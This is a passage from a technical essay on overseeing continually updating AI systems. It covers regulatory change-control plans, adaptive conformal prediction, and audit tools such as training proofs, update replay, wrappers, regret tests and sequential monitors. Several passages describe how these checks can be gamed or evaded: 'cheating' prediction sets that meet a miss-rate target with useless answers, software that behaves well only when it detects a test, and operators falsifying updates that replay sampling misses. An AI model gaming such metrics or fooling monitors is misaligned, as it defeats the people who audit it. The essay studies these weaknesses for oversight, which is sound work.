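The proposal that prompted the work of Feng and colleagues has become official guidance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final version from August 2025. It lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a plan for future changes together with the device. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new submission for each. As the earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out, a plan has three parts:

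- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, including how it will manage data, retrain the model and evaluate performance.
- The impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks.

The first part works like confinement, since it fixes which changes are possible, and the second works like approval. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another way to meet the law. The guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties and explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

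Feng and colleagues complained that the agency's 2019 discussion paper contained no specific design for the approval step. Someone reviewing a plan could use their results to ask which earlier versions each update must match, how many updates the error rate covers, and what happens if the patient population changes. A protocol that tests every update at the 5% level against its immediate predecessor would fail on the first two.

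The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" normally counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Recital 128, in the copy published by DATUREX, exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. Recitals only explain a law, but Article 43(4) of the 2024 text contains the same exemption. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes that the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the Act's implementation, makes to that text, so a provider should check the wording and dates there.

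The meaning of "determined in advance" is unclear for a system that updates itself every hour. The provider can't list the resulting policies, because they depend on data that do not exist yet. It can state the learning rule, and it may also be able to state a limit that every resulting policy will respect, such as a certified box of parameters. A bound on hard violation would be a weaker limit, since it allows some rounds to violate the constraint. An assessor could examine either limit before release, but would still have to decide whether the assumptions behind it will hold in use.

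For general-purpose models, someone also has to decide when a modified model has become a new one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) discusses measuring the change either directly, by comparing the two models' abilities or individual answers, or indirectly, based on how the modification was made. With either method, the choice of reference version matters as much as it does for medical software. If a model is updated weekly and compared only with the previous week's version, each change may be small, yet after a year the model may have little in common with the one the regulator assessed.

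## Holding an error rate at a target whatever the model does

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed a method that controls the error rate over the whole run without testing each update before it takes effect. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and it adjusts the size of the set after each round so that the share of sets that miss the true answer approaches a chosen target. This guarantee holds for any data and any model, including one that changes every round.

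### Wider after a miss, narrower after a hit

Suppose the routing service promises each customer a delivery window. A model forecasts the delivery time, and the service adds a margin of q hours on either side. The score of a delivery is the size of the forecast error, which in this example never exceeds B = 1 hour. The window misses if the score is larger than q. The operator wants a miss rate of α = 10%, so after each delivery the service sets

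q_{t+1} = q_t + s(e_t − α),

where s is the step size and e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With s = 0.05, a miss widens the margin by 2.7 minutes and a hit narrows it by 18 seconds. The margin stays level if the service misses once for every nine hits.

Gibbs and Candès adjusted a percentile of past scores. The simpler version here adjusts the threshold q itself, following *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). Its update has the same form as the price update in the primal-dual method, with e_t − α in place of the constraint value. Bounding the price was the hard part of that method, but bounding q is easy. Once q reaches B, the window contains every possible delivery time, so the next round is a hit and q falls. Once q drops below 0, the window is empty, so the next round is a miss and q rises. So q stays between −sα and B +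 s(1 − α), a range of width B + s.

Adding up the updates over T rounds cancels the intermediate thresholds. If M is the number of misses, this leaves

q_{T+1} − q_1 = s(M − αT),

and since the two thresholds differ by at most B + s,

|M − αT| ≤ (B + s)/s.

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.05/0.05 = 21. Over 1,000 rounds, the service misses between 79 and 121 times, a rate of 7.9% to 12.1%. After 100 rounds, it can miss up to 31 times. The allowance is still 21 after a million rounds, when it hardly affects the rate.

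The argument also applies to any stretch of consecutive rounds, because the thresholds at both ends lie in the same range. So the window violation of e_t − α is at most 21, and the service can miss at most 23 times in a row.

This derivation holds however the model makes its forecasts, even if the operator retrains, replaces or damages it between rounds. But the scores must be bounded, and the service must find out about every miss. If customers stop reporting late deliveries, the recorded miss rate will stay on target while the true rate rises. If reports are only delayed, a weaker bound still holds. The proof in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) splits the rounds into interleaved sequences, each with its own updates and bound. If each outcome arrives only in time to set the threshold five rounds later, there are five sequences, and the allowance grows from 21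 to 105.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of stock prices, with a target miss rate of 10%. A version that did not adapt failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae's stock during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's miss rate, averaged over two-year windows, stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. This was much better than the theorem guarantees, since at their step size of 0.005 it allows the number of misses to differ from the target by up to 181.

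### Meeting the target with useless answers

A service could also promise "some time within the possible range" for nine deliveries and give no delivery time for the tenth. It would meet the 10% target exactly after every ten rounds, and no customer would learn anything. The number of misses would never differ from its target by more than 0.9, compared with the 21 allowed for the adaptive method, so an auditor who ranked systems by long-run miss rate alone would rank this one first. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, call this strategy "cheating". *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a system as an experimental baseline, with "perfect validity but practically useless set predictions".

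The adaptive method itself starts to resemble this system if the operator chooses a large step size. With s = 10, the guarantee tightens to an allowance of 1.1 misses. But a single miss then raises the threshold by 9, so the service has to offer the widest and least informative window for the next eight or nine rounds.

Smaller steps reduce the problem but do not remove it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with any constant step size and a rational target, the method keeps returning to sets that are certain to contain the true outcome and sets that are certain to miss it, even if the model is fixed and the data are independent draws from one distribution. In a later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2023), Gibbs and Candès acknowledge the criticism that the method may reach its target only because errors in opposite directions cancel.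 The same cancellation weakens bounds on net violation.

The misses can also fall on the same people. If 5% of deliveries go to one island, the service could miss all of them and about 5% of the rest, and still have an overall miss rate of 10%.

### Stricter requirements

Bastani and colleagues rule out both failures by requiring the right miss rate within each group of cases and for each range of threshold values. The groups may overlap, so a customer can count both as an islander and as a business. The cheating system fails this requirement because its miss rate is 0% when it offers everything and 100% when it offers nothing. For a group and threshold range that occur together in n rounds, the miss rate is within about 1/√n of the target, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is one percentage point for 10,000 rounds. Even a correct predictor would be off by about this much through chance.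 However, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that the result needs the scores to have a smooth distribution, so it is no longer free of assumptions about the data.

Another requirement is low regret. The threshold update is online gradient descent on the "pinball loss", which, for a 10% target, is 0.9 for each unit by which the score exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Suppose delivery errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour. The best fixed margin is then 0.9 hours, with an average loss of 0.045. The cheating system's average loss is 0.09, so its regret grows in proportion to T. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) goes further by keeping regret at order √k, up to logarithms, on every interval of k rounds, for all k at once. Good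 results before a sudden change therefore can't make up for poor results afterwards. The paper warns that a regret bound does not imply a bound on the miss rate, or the reverse, so each algorithm needs a proof of both.

Operators also have to choose the step size without knowing how fast conditions will change. The method adapts slowly if the steps are small and oscillates if they are large. Gibbs and Candès (2023) run copies of the method with different step sizes in parallel and favour those that have done well recently. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, instead recompute all recent forecast errors with the latest model whenever new data arrive. This made intervals up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, but it works only for certain kinds of regression model. Srinivas (2025), in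 *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, argues that a guarantee on the miss rate also needs a guarantee on set size, which most papers only measure in experiments.

Angelopoulos and colleagues let the steps shrink over time, slightly faster than 1/√t. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold then settles at the correct value and the miss probability in each round approaches the target. The long-run bound is looser, however, because the allowance is now (B + s_1)/s_T, where s_1 and s_T are the first and last step sizes. With steps of t^(−0.6), a million deliveries could include 100,000 misses plus or minus about 8,000, compared with plus or minus 21 for a constant step of 0.05.

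Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two versions on electricity demand in New South Wales and on image recognition. The miss rate over the last 1,000 rounds was steadier with constant steps. They attribute this to "overcorrecting": after a few chance misses in a row, the method makes sure of a hit by offering a far too wide interval. An auditor who sees a miss rate steadier than chance would produce therefore has reason to look at the sets themselves.

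### The cost of tight enforcement

In November 2026, Gui and colleagues worked out how much of this overcorrection is unavoidable for any method. They require the number of misses to stay within κT^(1−β) of its target after every round T, on every possible data sequence, where κ is a fixed constant and a larger β means tighter enforcement. They then ask how such a learner performs when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

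They compare the learner with an ideal predictor that knows the distribution and has exactly a 10% chance of missing in every round. The learner's penalty is the number of rounds in which only one of the two misses. On average, this penalty is at least the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the learner's miss probability and 10%.

The ideal predictor's misses behave like independent tosses of a biased coin, so their total over T rounds has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T). With α at 10%, that is 9.5 for 1,000 rounds and 300 for a million. The ideal predictor would end within 21 misses of its target in most runs of 1,000 rounds, but in only about one in twenty runs of a million. A learner that must always stay within 21 therefore has to depart from the correct probabilities, missing less than 10% of the time after a run of bad luck and more than 10% after a run of good luck.

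To calculate the total number of disagreements between the learner and the ideal predictor, Gui and colleagues divide the run into blocks of order T^(2−2β) rounds. Within a block, the ideal predictor's count typically drifts from its target by the square root of the block's length, which is of order T^(1−β). The constraint lets the learner's count drift by the same order. If the blocks are a constant factor longer, the ideal count drifts about twice as far as the learner's can, and the two must disagree often enough to account for the difference. Each block therefore adds order T^(1−β) disagreements, and with about T^(2β−1) blocks, the total is of order T^β. For β = 0.75 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, there are 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds, with about 32 disagreements in each.

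Even without enforcement, any learner that has to estimate the distribution from data will disagree with the ideal predictor in on the order of √T rounds. When β is at most 1/2, the permitted deviation grows at least as fast as the natural fluctuation, so enforcing the limit adds no more than order √T and leaves the rate unchanged. When β is above 1/2, enforcement adds more than order √T and determines the rate. The table gives the orders and their values for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

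| β | Permitted deviation | Lowest possible disagreement | Disagreement of the adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | T^0.7: 15,800 | T^0.5: 1,000 | T^0.65: 7,900 |
| 0.5 | T^0.5: 1,000 | T^0.5: 1,000 | T^0.75: 31,600 |
| 0.7 | T^0.3: 63 | T^0.7: 15,800 | T^0.85: 126,000 |
| 1 | constant | proportional to T | proportional to T |

The adaptive method is worse than necessary for every β strictly between 0 and 1, because each observation moves its threshold even when the threshold is already right. In the delivery example with constant steps of 0.05, a miss at the ideal margin of 0.9 lowers the chance of another miss from 10% to 5.5%, although the deliveries haven't changed. The miss probability keeps varying around 10%, with a standard deviation of almost five percentage points.

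Gui and colleagues reach the lowest possible order with a simpler rule. The learner sets its threshold from all past scores, as ordinary conformal prediction does, and keeps a running count of its misses. It overrides this threshold only when the next outcome could break the constraint, offering every possible answer if a miss would take the count too high and none if a hit would leave it too low. The cheating system makes the same two moves, but the learner almost never used them in simulations of 250,000 rounds at β = 0.3.

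In safety the worry is too many misses, so it makes little sense to give an empty answer deliberately to keep the miss rate up. Gui and colleagues also analyse limits that are tight on only one side, and show that the disagreement then stays at order √T. Suppose the ideal predictor had to keep its excess misses below 21 over a million rounds, with no lower limit. A random-walk estimate suggests it would have to turn about 220 misses into hits. With limits of 21 on both sides, it would have to change roughly 2,100 outcomes. In a run a hundred times as long, the one-sided figure would grow about tenfold and the two-sided figure a hundredfold. An auditor who wants a tight guarantee should therefore ask for an upper limit only.

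### From prediction sets to decisions

Someone given a set of possible answers still has to decide what to do. In *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) consider a factory that must decide whether to run as planned or cut its electricity use before it knows whether the price will spike. Acting directly on predicted probabilities is risky when they are slightly wrong. For example, if protection against a storm costs a tenth of the damage it prevents, it is worth buying only when the chance of a storm is above 10%, so a forecast of 15% leads to the wrong decision if the true chance is 5%. Their method chooses the size of each set by its likely effect on the decision, and picks an action that limits the expected loss if the outcome falls outside the set.

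The long-run miss rate still converges to its target at rate 1/T on every data sequence. However, the choice of action depends on how likely a miss is in a particular round, which the long-run rate does not give, so the method needs a separate correction for those probabilities. Its regret bounds against the best possible action also depend on how accurate the probabilities are. The assumption-free guarantee therefore covers the sets but not the quality of the decisions. On four forecasting problems, the method had a lower average loss than the alternatives tested.

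Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, dispense with the sets and apply the update to the decision itself. A single number λ controls how aggressively the system acts, and after each round it changes by

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + s(ε − loss_t),

where ε is the tolerated average loss and losses lie between 0 and 1. Adding up the updates bounds the average loss after t rounds by

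ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/s + K)/t.

Here λ_safe is a setting cautious enough that if the system stays at or below it for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε. The routing service could use its fast share as λ, starting at 0.5 with steps of 0.05. If a share of 0 is safe within one round, the total loss can exceed its target by at most 11, however long the service runs.

This theorem assumes that λ_safe exists. Prediction sets satisfy this automatically because they can always include every answer, but a car at speed may have no safe action left. Someone who knows the application therefore has to establish that the assumption holds. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the decisions are useful.

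Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a crowded area, using recorded pedestrian movements. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest of four step sizes, the robot averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. With the three larger step sizes, it crossed without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner that used adaptive prediction sets took about 25 seconds and collided at every step size tried. Sometimes its sets grew so large that no path remained, and pedestrians walked into the robot while it stood still.

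## What an auditor can check

A proof about a learning rule protects no one unless the system actually runs that rule. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, sort the proposals for regulating software that sets prices. Four of the approaches they list can be used on any learner:

| Check | What the auditor needs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
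| Verify the learning rule | the code and a proof about it | the property holds in every run that meets the proof's assumptions, if this code is what runs |
| Test on prepared inputs | a copy of the learner | the learner behaved acceptably on those inputs |
| Require a wrapper | control over the last step before an action takes effect | every action that goes through the wrapper has the property |
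| Audit the transcript | records of the run | the run so far had the property, up to statistical error |

### Verifying the rule, and that it runs

An auditor can compare the code of a projection or price algorithm with the formula in its theorem, because the update is only a few lines long. A regulator could also publish a formal specification and ban any algorithm that lacks a machine-checkable proof that it meets the specification. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object that reading code takes costly expert work and can leak trade secrets, and that the code of a deep neural network reveals little about its behaviour. These objections apply less to a short published update rule. The harder problem is that an outsider who has read the code doesn't know whether the operator is running it.

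In a zero-knowledge proof of training, a technique from cryptography, the operator first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the data and the model without revealing them. The operator then proves that running the named algorithm on the committed data produces the committed model. Under the definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), an honest operator can always produce a valid proof, nobody can produce one without having such data and such a model, and the proof reveals nothing else. The scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) rejects the proof if the operator skips or reorders an update, changes a setting such as the step size, or uses data that the agreed policy excludes. Any of these changes could invalidate a violation bound.

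The time needed to prove an update depends on the size of the model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that one existing system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single update of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, a learner could make at most about 96 proved updates a day. The routing service's update takes only a handful of arithmetic operations, so proving time should not be an obstacle there.

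For language models, Liang and colleagues have the operator prove a finished model's test performance instead of its updates. The operator commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the operator can't tune the model to them. For the operations their prototype covers, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each proof covers only one policy, so each updated policy needs its own commitment, questions and proof.

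Replaying a random sample of updates takes less computation than proving them all. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the operator keeps a signed chain of records containing fingerprints of the data used and of the model before and after each update. The system replays some updates and compares the results with the records. This slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. If each update has a 1% chance of replay, an operator who falsifies 300 updates escapes detection about 5% of the time, but one who falsifies a single update escapes 99% of the time. Replay is therefore likely to expose an operator who runs a different rule throughout, but it will usually miss a single forbidden step. The practical version also depends on the operator being unable to forge or alter a small obfuscated program that signs the records.

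Honest replays can also give different results, because processors round numbers differently. *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) measures how much honest runs differ and rejects only larger differences. It caught every attack tested and added 14.3% computing overhead, but it does not aim to detect deviations within the measured range, and it relies on a committee with an honest majority. A small learner can avoid the rounding problem by using integer arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine.

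An auditor can also confirm which program is running if it runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that lets a remote party check a hash of the program. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical, because most are on ordinary processors rather than the faster chips used for training. A short update rule would fit easily. But customers of large cloud services often cannot use this check. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers it through the interfaces that serve their models.

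All these methods take the inputs as given. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes providers who forge the committed dataset. If the routing service records a cap of 0.7 when the true cap is 0.5, it can still produce a valid proof of its projection, even though it projected onto the wrong set. In the fine-tuning service that *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) studies, the client supplies the data and so knows what they should be. A regulator could make a cap checkable too by signing each value it issues.

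### Prepared inputs and wrappers

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that all auditors should at least be able to query a system with inputs they choose. Such queries let an auditor examine situations that have not arisen yet, without the operator having to reveal its algorithm. To query a learner, the auditor has to prepare whole sequences of inputs, because the action in round 100 depends on the 99 rounds before it. If the cap can take two values in each of 100 rounds, there are more than 10^30 possible sequences. The auditor must also test a copy of the learner, because the deployed one would learn from the test.

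Hartline and colleagues add that real inputs may differ greatly from simulated ones, and that software can detect a test and behave well only then, as Volkswagen's did in emissions testing. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but "never to show their absence". A test can still disprove a claimed bound. If a sequence meets the theorem's assumptions but produces more violation than the theorem allows, either the code or the theorem is wrong. The onion-shaped construction from the lower bound on projection would be a good test case, because its author designed it to be as hard as possible.

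A wrapper is a separate piece of code that sits between the learner and the world and provides the guarantee. Hartline and colleagues describe a proposal by Chassang and Ortner to require sellers to attach a "pricing wrapper" that keeps the regret of the combined system low. For the routing service, a wrapper could be one line that cuts the fast share to the cap before any work is sent. The auditor would then have to read only that line, even if the learner were a neural network that no theorem covers. A wrapper this small could also run in a trusted execution environment while the learner runs elsewhere.

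That line works only if the wrapper has the cap before the service acts. If the cap is revealed only afterwards, or depends on an unknown rate of harm, the wrapper must contain one of the learning algorithms described earlier and rely on the same assumptions. The auditor also has to make sure no work bypasses the wrapper.

### Auditing prices from a transcript

In simulations of pricing software, common learning algorithms have set prices above the competitive level without communicating. Under current US law, such pricing is generally legal unless the sellers have an agreement. Hartline and colleagues therefore propose a test for collusion that uses only each seller's own data. They define collusion as keeping a price higher than is in the seller's own interest, given what the others charge, so a seller who responds to the market about as profitably as possible is not colluding by this definition.

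They measure the distance from that ideal by calibrated regret. Let c be the cost of a unit and x_t(p) the demand the seller would face at price p in round t, so that its profit is u_t(p) = (p − c)·x_t(p). Then

calibrated regret = the maximum over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)],

where σ is any rule that replaces each price with another, such as "post 0.60 whenever you posted 0.66". Ordinary regret compares the seller only with a single fixed price. Calibrated regret is also an average per round, whereas the regret bounds in earlier sections were totals.

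An example from the 2024 paper shows why the difference matters. Two sellers compete for buyers whose valuations of each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first seller has a cost of 0.1 and can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its competitor's price. This earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than any single price would, so its ordinary regret is negative. But if it replaced 0.66 with 0.60, it would earn about 0.191. Its calibrated regret is therefore at least 0.013, so an auditor can detect the high price by checking calibrated regret.

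The auditor cannot calculate this directly, because the records show demand only at the price the seller posted. The transcript must therefore also contain the probability with which the algorithm chose each price. The test then has four steps:

1. In each round, divide the observed demand by the probability of the posted price, and record zero demand for all other prices. If a price has a 10% probability and a demand of 0.34, the auditor records 3.4 in about one round in ten and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.34.
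2. For each price, find the replacement that would have raised average profit most, and add up these gains.
3. Repeat this for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keep the lowest result.
4. Add an error margin, and pass the seller if the total is at most 2r, where r is the tolerated regret.

A seller who has provided too little information gets a large error margin and fails. With k possible prices, a highest price P and a probability of at least π for every price, the test has an error probability of at most α if

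T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) · (kP/r)² · (1/π + 1)².

The required number of rounds can be enormous. With ten prices up to 1, a tolerated regret of 0.05 and α = 5%, a seller who posts each price with a probability of at least 2% needs about 1.7 billion rounds. The seller also has to choose at random in a fifth of them, which could add 0.2 to its regret, four times the tolerated level. Lowering the minimum probability to 0.1% keeps the added regret to 0.01 but raises the requirement to about 660 billion rounds. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and recommend the test for online markets with very frequent sales.

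### Prices the seller never posts

Requiring a positive probability for every price excludes many honest sellers, such as a shop that wants to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. The 2025 version of the test instead assumes the highest possible demand at prices the seller never posted. Since demand does not rise with price, demand at such a price can be at most the demand at the next lower price the seller did post. The auditor uses that maximum, or full demand if the seller posted no lower price. The resulting pessimistic regret is the highest regret consistent with the records.

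For the shop, assuming that 3.00 sells as well as 2.99 adds at most one cent per sale to the estimated regret. But suppose a seller always posts 0.60, with demand of 0.34, and could have charged up to 0.95. The auditor must assume that demand would have been the same at 0.95, so the estimated regret is about 0.12, whatever the seller's cost. To pass, the seller has to try high prices occasionally and show that demand falls. Hartline and colleagues prove that any test that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret must be at least this strict.

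If the learner's probabilities change slowly, an auditor who can't see them can estimate them from the prices posted in nearby rounds. If no probability moves by more than one in a million per round, the estimates for ten prices over a million rounds are within about four percentage points of the true values, with 95% confidence. Nobody has yet designed a test that confirms from the prices alone that the probabilities change this slowly.

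### Costs the auditor does not know

The third step of the test assumes whichever plausible cost is most favorable to the seller, so some collusive outcomes pass. In Hartline and colleagues' 2025 simulation, two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. They mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the test if the regulator knew its true cost, but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible.

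The software had received the true cost. Hartline and colleagues conclude that a regulator may need to investigate what costs are reasonable in the market, and that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter. Their comparison uses the estimates without the error margin. For a million rounds, the formula gives a margin larger than any possible regret, so the full test would have failed both sellers however they behaved.

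### One run, not the algorithm

Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin before the first round, then runs a collusive algorithm on heads and a competitive one on tails. If the coin lands tails, the seller passes the audit. Hartline and colleagues would pass it even if the auditor had evidence of the coin toss, because their definition depends only on what happened in this run.

They also prove that no one could judge the algorithm itself by testing the transcript. The expected regret of the coin-tossing algorithm lies between the regrets of its two branches, but any transcript comes from only one branch. A longer transcript gives a more precise estimate of that branch's regret but no information about the other branch. So the auditor can't infer from a pass what would happen if the seller restarted the software. A proof about the learning rule would have to cover both branches.

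### Repeated tests on a changing learner

The 2024 paper leaves open how to audit continuously, without fixing the number of rounds in advance. Ordinary statistical tests don't suit this because the risk of a false alarm grows each time the auditor checks the data, just as errors build up over repeated tests of updates.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with an imaginary gambler who bets against the operator's claim. They test whether a model treats two groups alike, but the method also works for a violation rate. Suppose the routing service claims that the chance of a violation is at most 10% in every round. The gambler starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by 1.9 after each violation and by 0.9 after each safe round. At a rate of exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain.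 If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20 by Ville's inequality, however often the auditor looks. If the true rate is 20%, the gambler typically reaches 20 units after about 70 rounds.

The argument still holds if the learner changes after every round, as long as the claim about the next round is true given everything that came before. The auditor must also fix each bet before the outcome is known.

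Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, apply sequential testing to image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to new, unlabelled data. Their starting hypothesis is that all is well: at every time t, the average error of the models used so far is no higher than the original model's error plus a tolerance. The monitor works as follows:

1. Before release, labelled data give an upper bound U on the original model's error.
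2. During use, a confidence sequence, which remains valid at every look, gives a lower bound L_t on the average error so far.
3. The alarm sounds as soon as L_t exceeds U plus the tolerance.

The chance of any false alarm during the run is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities, which was 20% in the experiments (2.5% plus 17.5%). The guarantee requires bounded losses and independent data, but it holds regardless of how the model updates itself or how the data shift.

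### Monitoring without labels

Step 2 requires someone to say which predictions were wrong, and in this setting nobody does. Schirmer and colleagues therefore flag the predictions about which the model is least confident. By simple counting,

error rate = share flagged − correct predictions flagged + errors not flagged,

with all terms as shares of the total. Only the share flagged is visible during use. The extra assumption is that, on average, the correct predictions flagged exceed the errors not flagged by no more than the share of correct predictions flagged on the original data. The error rate is then at least the share flagged now minus that original share. If the model flags 30% of cases and the original share was 6%, the error rate is at least 24%.

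The alarm worked well in most of the experiments. Under severe image noise, it sounded within 25 steps for all the adaptation methods tested. It stayed silent on undisturbed images and on satellite photographs where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. The alarm also sounded soon after the researchers set the learning rate so high that the model assigned every image to the same class. But for methods that adapt only the network's last layer, the model's low confidence was too weak a signal, so the alarm failed under severe noise. Measuring how far an image lay from the typical example of its class worked better.

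The assumption held in nearly all these cases, but checking it requires labels, which the operator doesn't have. So when a monitor that works without labels raises no alarm, the model may be fine or the assumption may be false.

Averaging over the whole run also delays the alarm. If a model's error rate is 5% for 10,000 rounds and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 5,000 rounds to reach 10%, because the early rounds offset the later ones, as they do in net violation.

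Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, avoids this by starting a new confidence sequence every month and raising an alarm when the sequences no longer have any value in common. Xu monitored two models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early, one retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. A test for a weakened link between the models' scores and actual repayments, run from a fixed start, never raised an alarm for either model. The restarting method detected that the link had weakened for the frozen model in April 2018, and that it had strengthened for the retrained one in August 2019. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because it ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, whereas the fixed-start test has at most a 5% chance of ever giving one.

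### How precisely a sample fixes the violation rate

An auditor who can check even one case per round does not need the assumption about confidence. Suppose the routing service handles many jobs in each round, and the auditor picks one at random and checks whether it broke a rule. After n rounds, the simple confidence sequence in Asiaee (2026), *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, puts the true rate within

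√(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)) of the measured rate, where δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²).

The shares δ_n for all possible looks add up to the total error probability δ, as in Sengupta's error budget for updates. Asiaee states the result for independent draws from one population. The inequality behind it also holds if the violation rate changes every round in response to earlier rounds, and the interval then covers the average of those rates. The table uses δ = 5%.

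| Rounds | Error bar for one look, planned in advance | Error bar for looks after every round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 percentage points | ±26 |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | ±9.5 |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 | ±3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.14 | ±0.4 |

If the law allows a violation rate of 5%, an auditor with 10,000 rounds can certify the service when the measured rate is below 1.6% and accuse it when the rate is above 8.4%. Between those rates, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare a test's starting hypothesis to a legal presumption. Schirmer and colleagues presume that the model is sound until the data show otherwise, while Hartline and colleagues require the seller to demonstrate low regret. An operator with a measured rate of 5% would pass under the first presumption and fail under the second.

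After a million rounds, the error bar still corresponds to about 4,000 rounds, so this sample could not confirm a theorem's bound of 1,000 bad rounds. A longer run would not help, because the error in the total grows like √(T log T), faster than a bound of order √T. Asiaee also gives a confidence sequence based on betting, which tightens when the results vary little, as they do when violations are rare. In the experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples.

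If the log records the exact share and cap for every round, the auditor can calculate the net, window and hard violation without statistical error by subtracting each cap from its share and adding up the results. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a provider commits to its data and model, and auditors can later request any calculation on them with a proof that the answer is correct. An operator could use the same technique to prove its total violation without disclosing the log, which would keep its business data private. If the log contains noisy readings instead of exact values, adding them up does not determine the hard violation, for the reasons given earlier.

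### The next round

If a policy is fixed and conditions don't change, a low violation rate in the past is good evidence that the rate will stay low. A learner keeps changing its policy, so the confidence sequence describes only the average violation rate over the policies it has already used. The next update can still take the learner over its limit, as happened with the service that ignored its cap.

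A proved bound limits future violation, and exact records of past violation can tighten that limit. Suppose a learner controls two shares and projects onto every limit seen so far, with a proved maximum of 400 for its hard violation over a million rounds. If exact records show a total of 150 after 600,000 rounds, the remaining 400,000 can add at most 250, rather than the 400 that the theorem alone would allow. At most 2,500 of those remaining rounds can therefore exceed their limit by 0.1 or more. The records alone would not limit later violation. The calculation holds only while the operator keeps running the same rule, so the auditor needs continuing evidence of that, such as a proof or a replayed sample for each new batch of updates.

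If the recorded total ever passes 400, the operator has changed the rule or one of the theorem's assumptions has failed. With the full loss and limit functions in the log, the auditor can find out which by recomputing each update and checking whether any slope was steeper than the theorem allows.

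## When an opponent knows the learning rule

Suppliers and competitors can read a published learning rule just as auditors can, or work it out by watching how the system reacts.

Some theorems hold even if the opponent knows the learning rule. The bounds for adversarial limits already cover an opponent who sees each action before choosing the loss and the limit. Knowing a deterministic rule and its past inputs only lets the opponent predict that action, so it gives no further advantage. Other theorems restrict what the opponent can know or control. Yu and colleagues' bounds for random limits assume that nobody chooses the losses in response to the draws. Aggarwal lets the opponent react to the current action but not control the meter's errors.

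Even the strongest of these bounds covers only the limits that the learner receives, which someone may have falsified.

### Choosing when the violations fall

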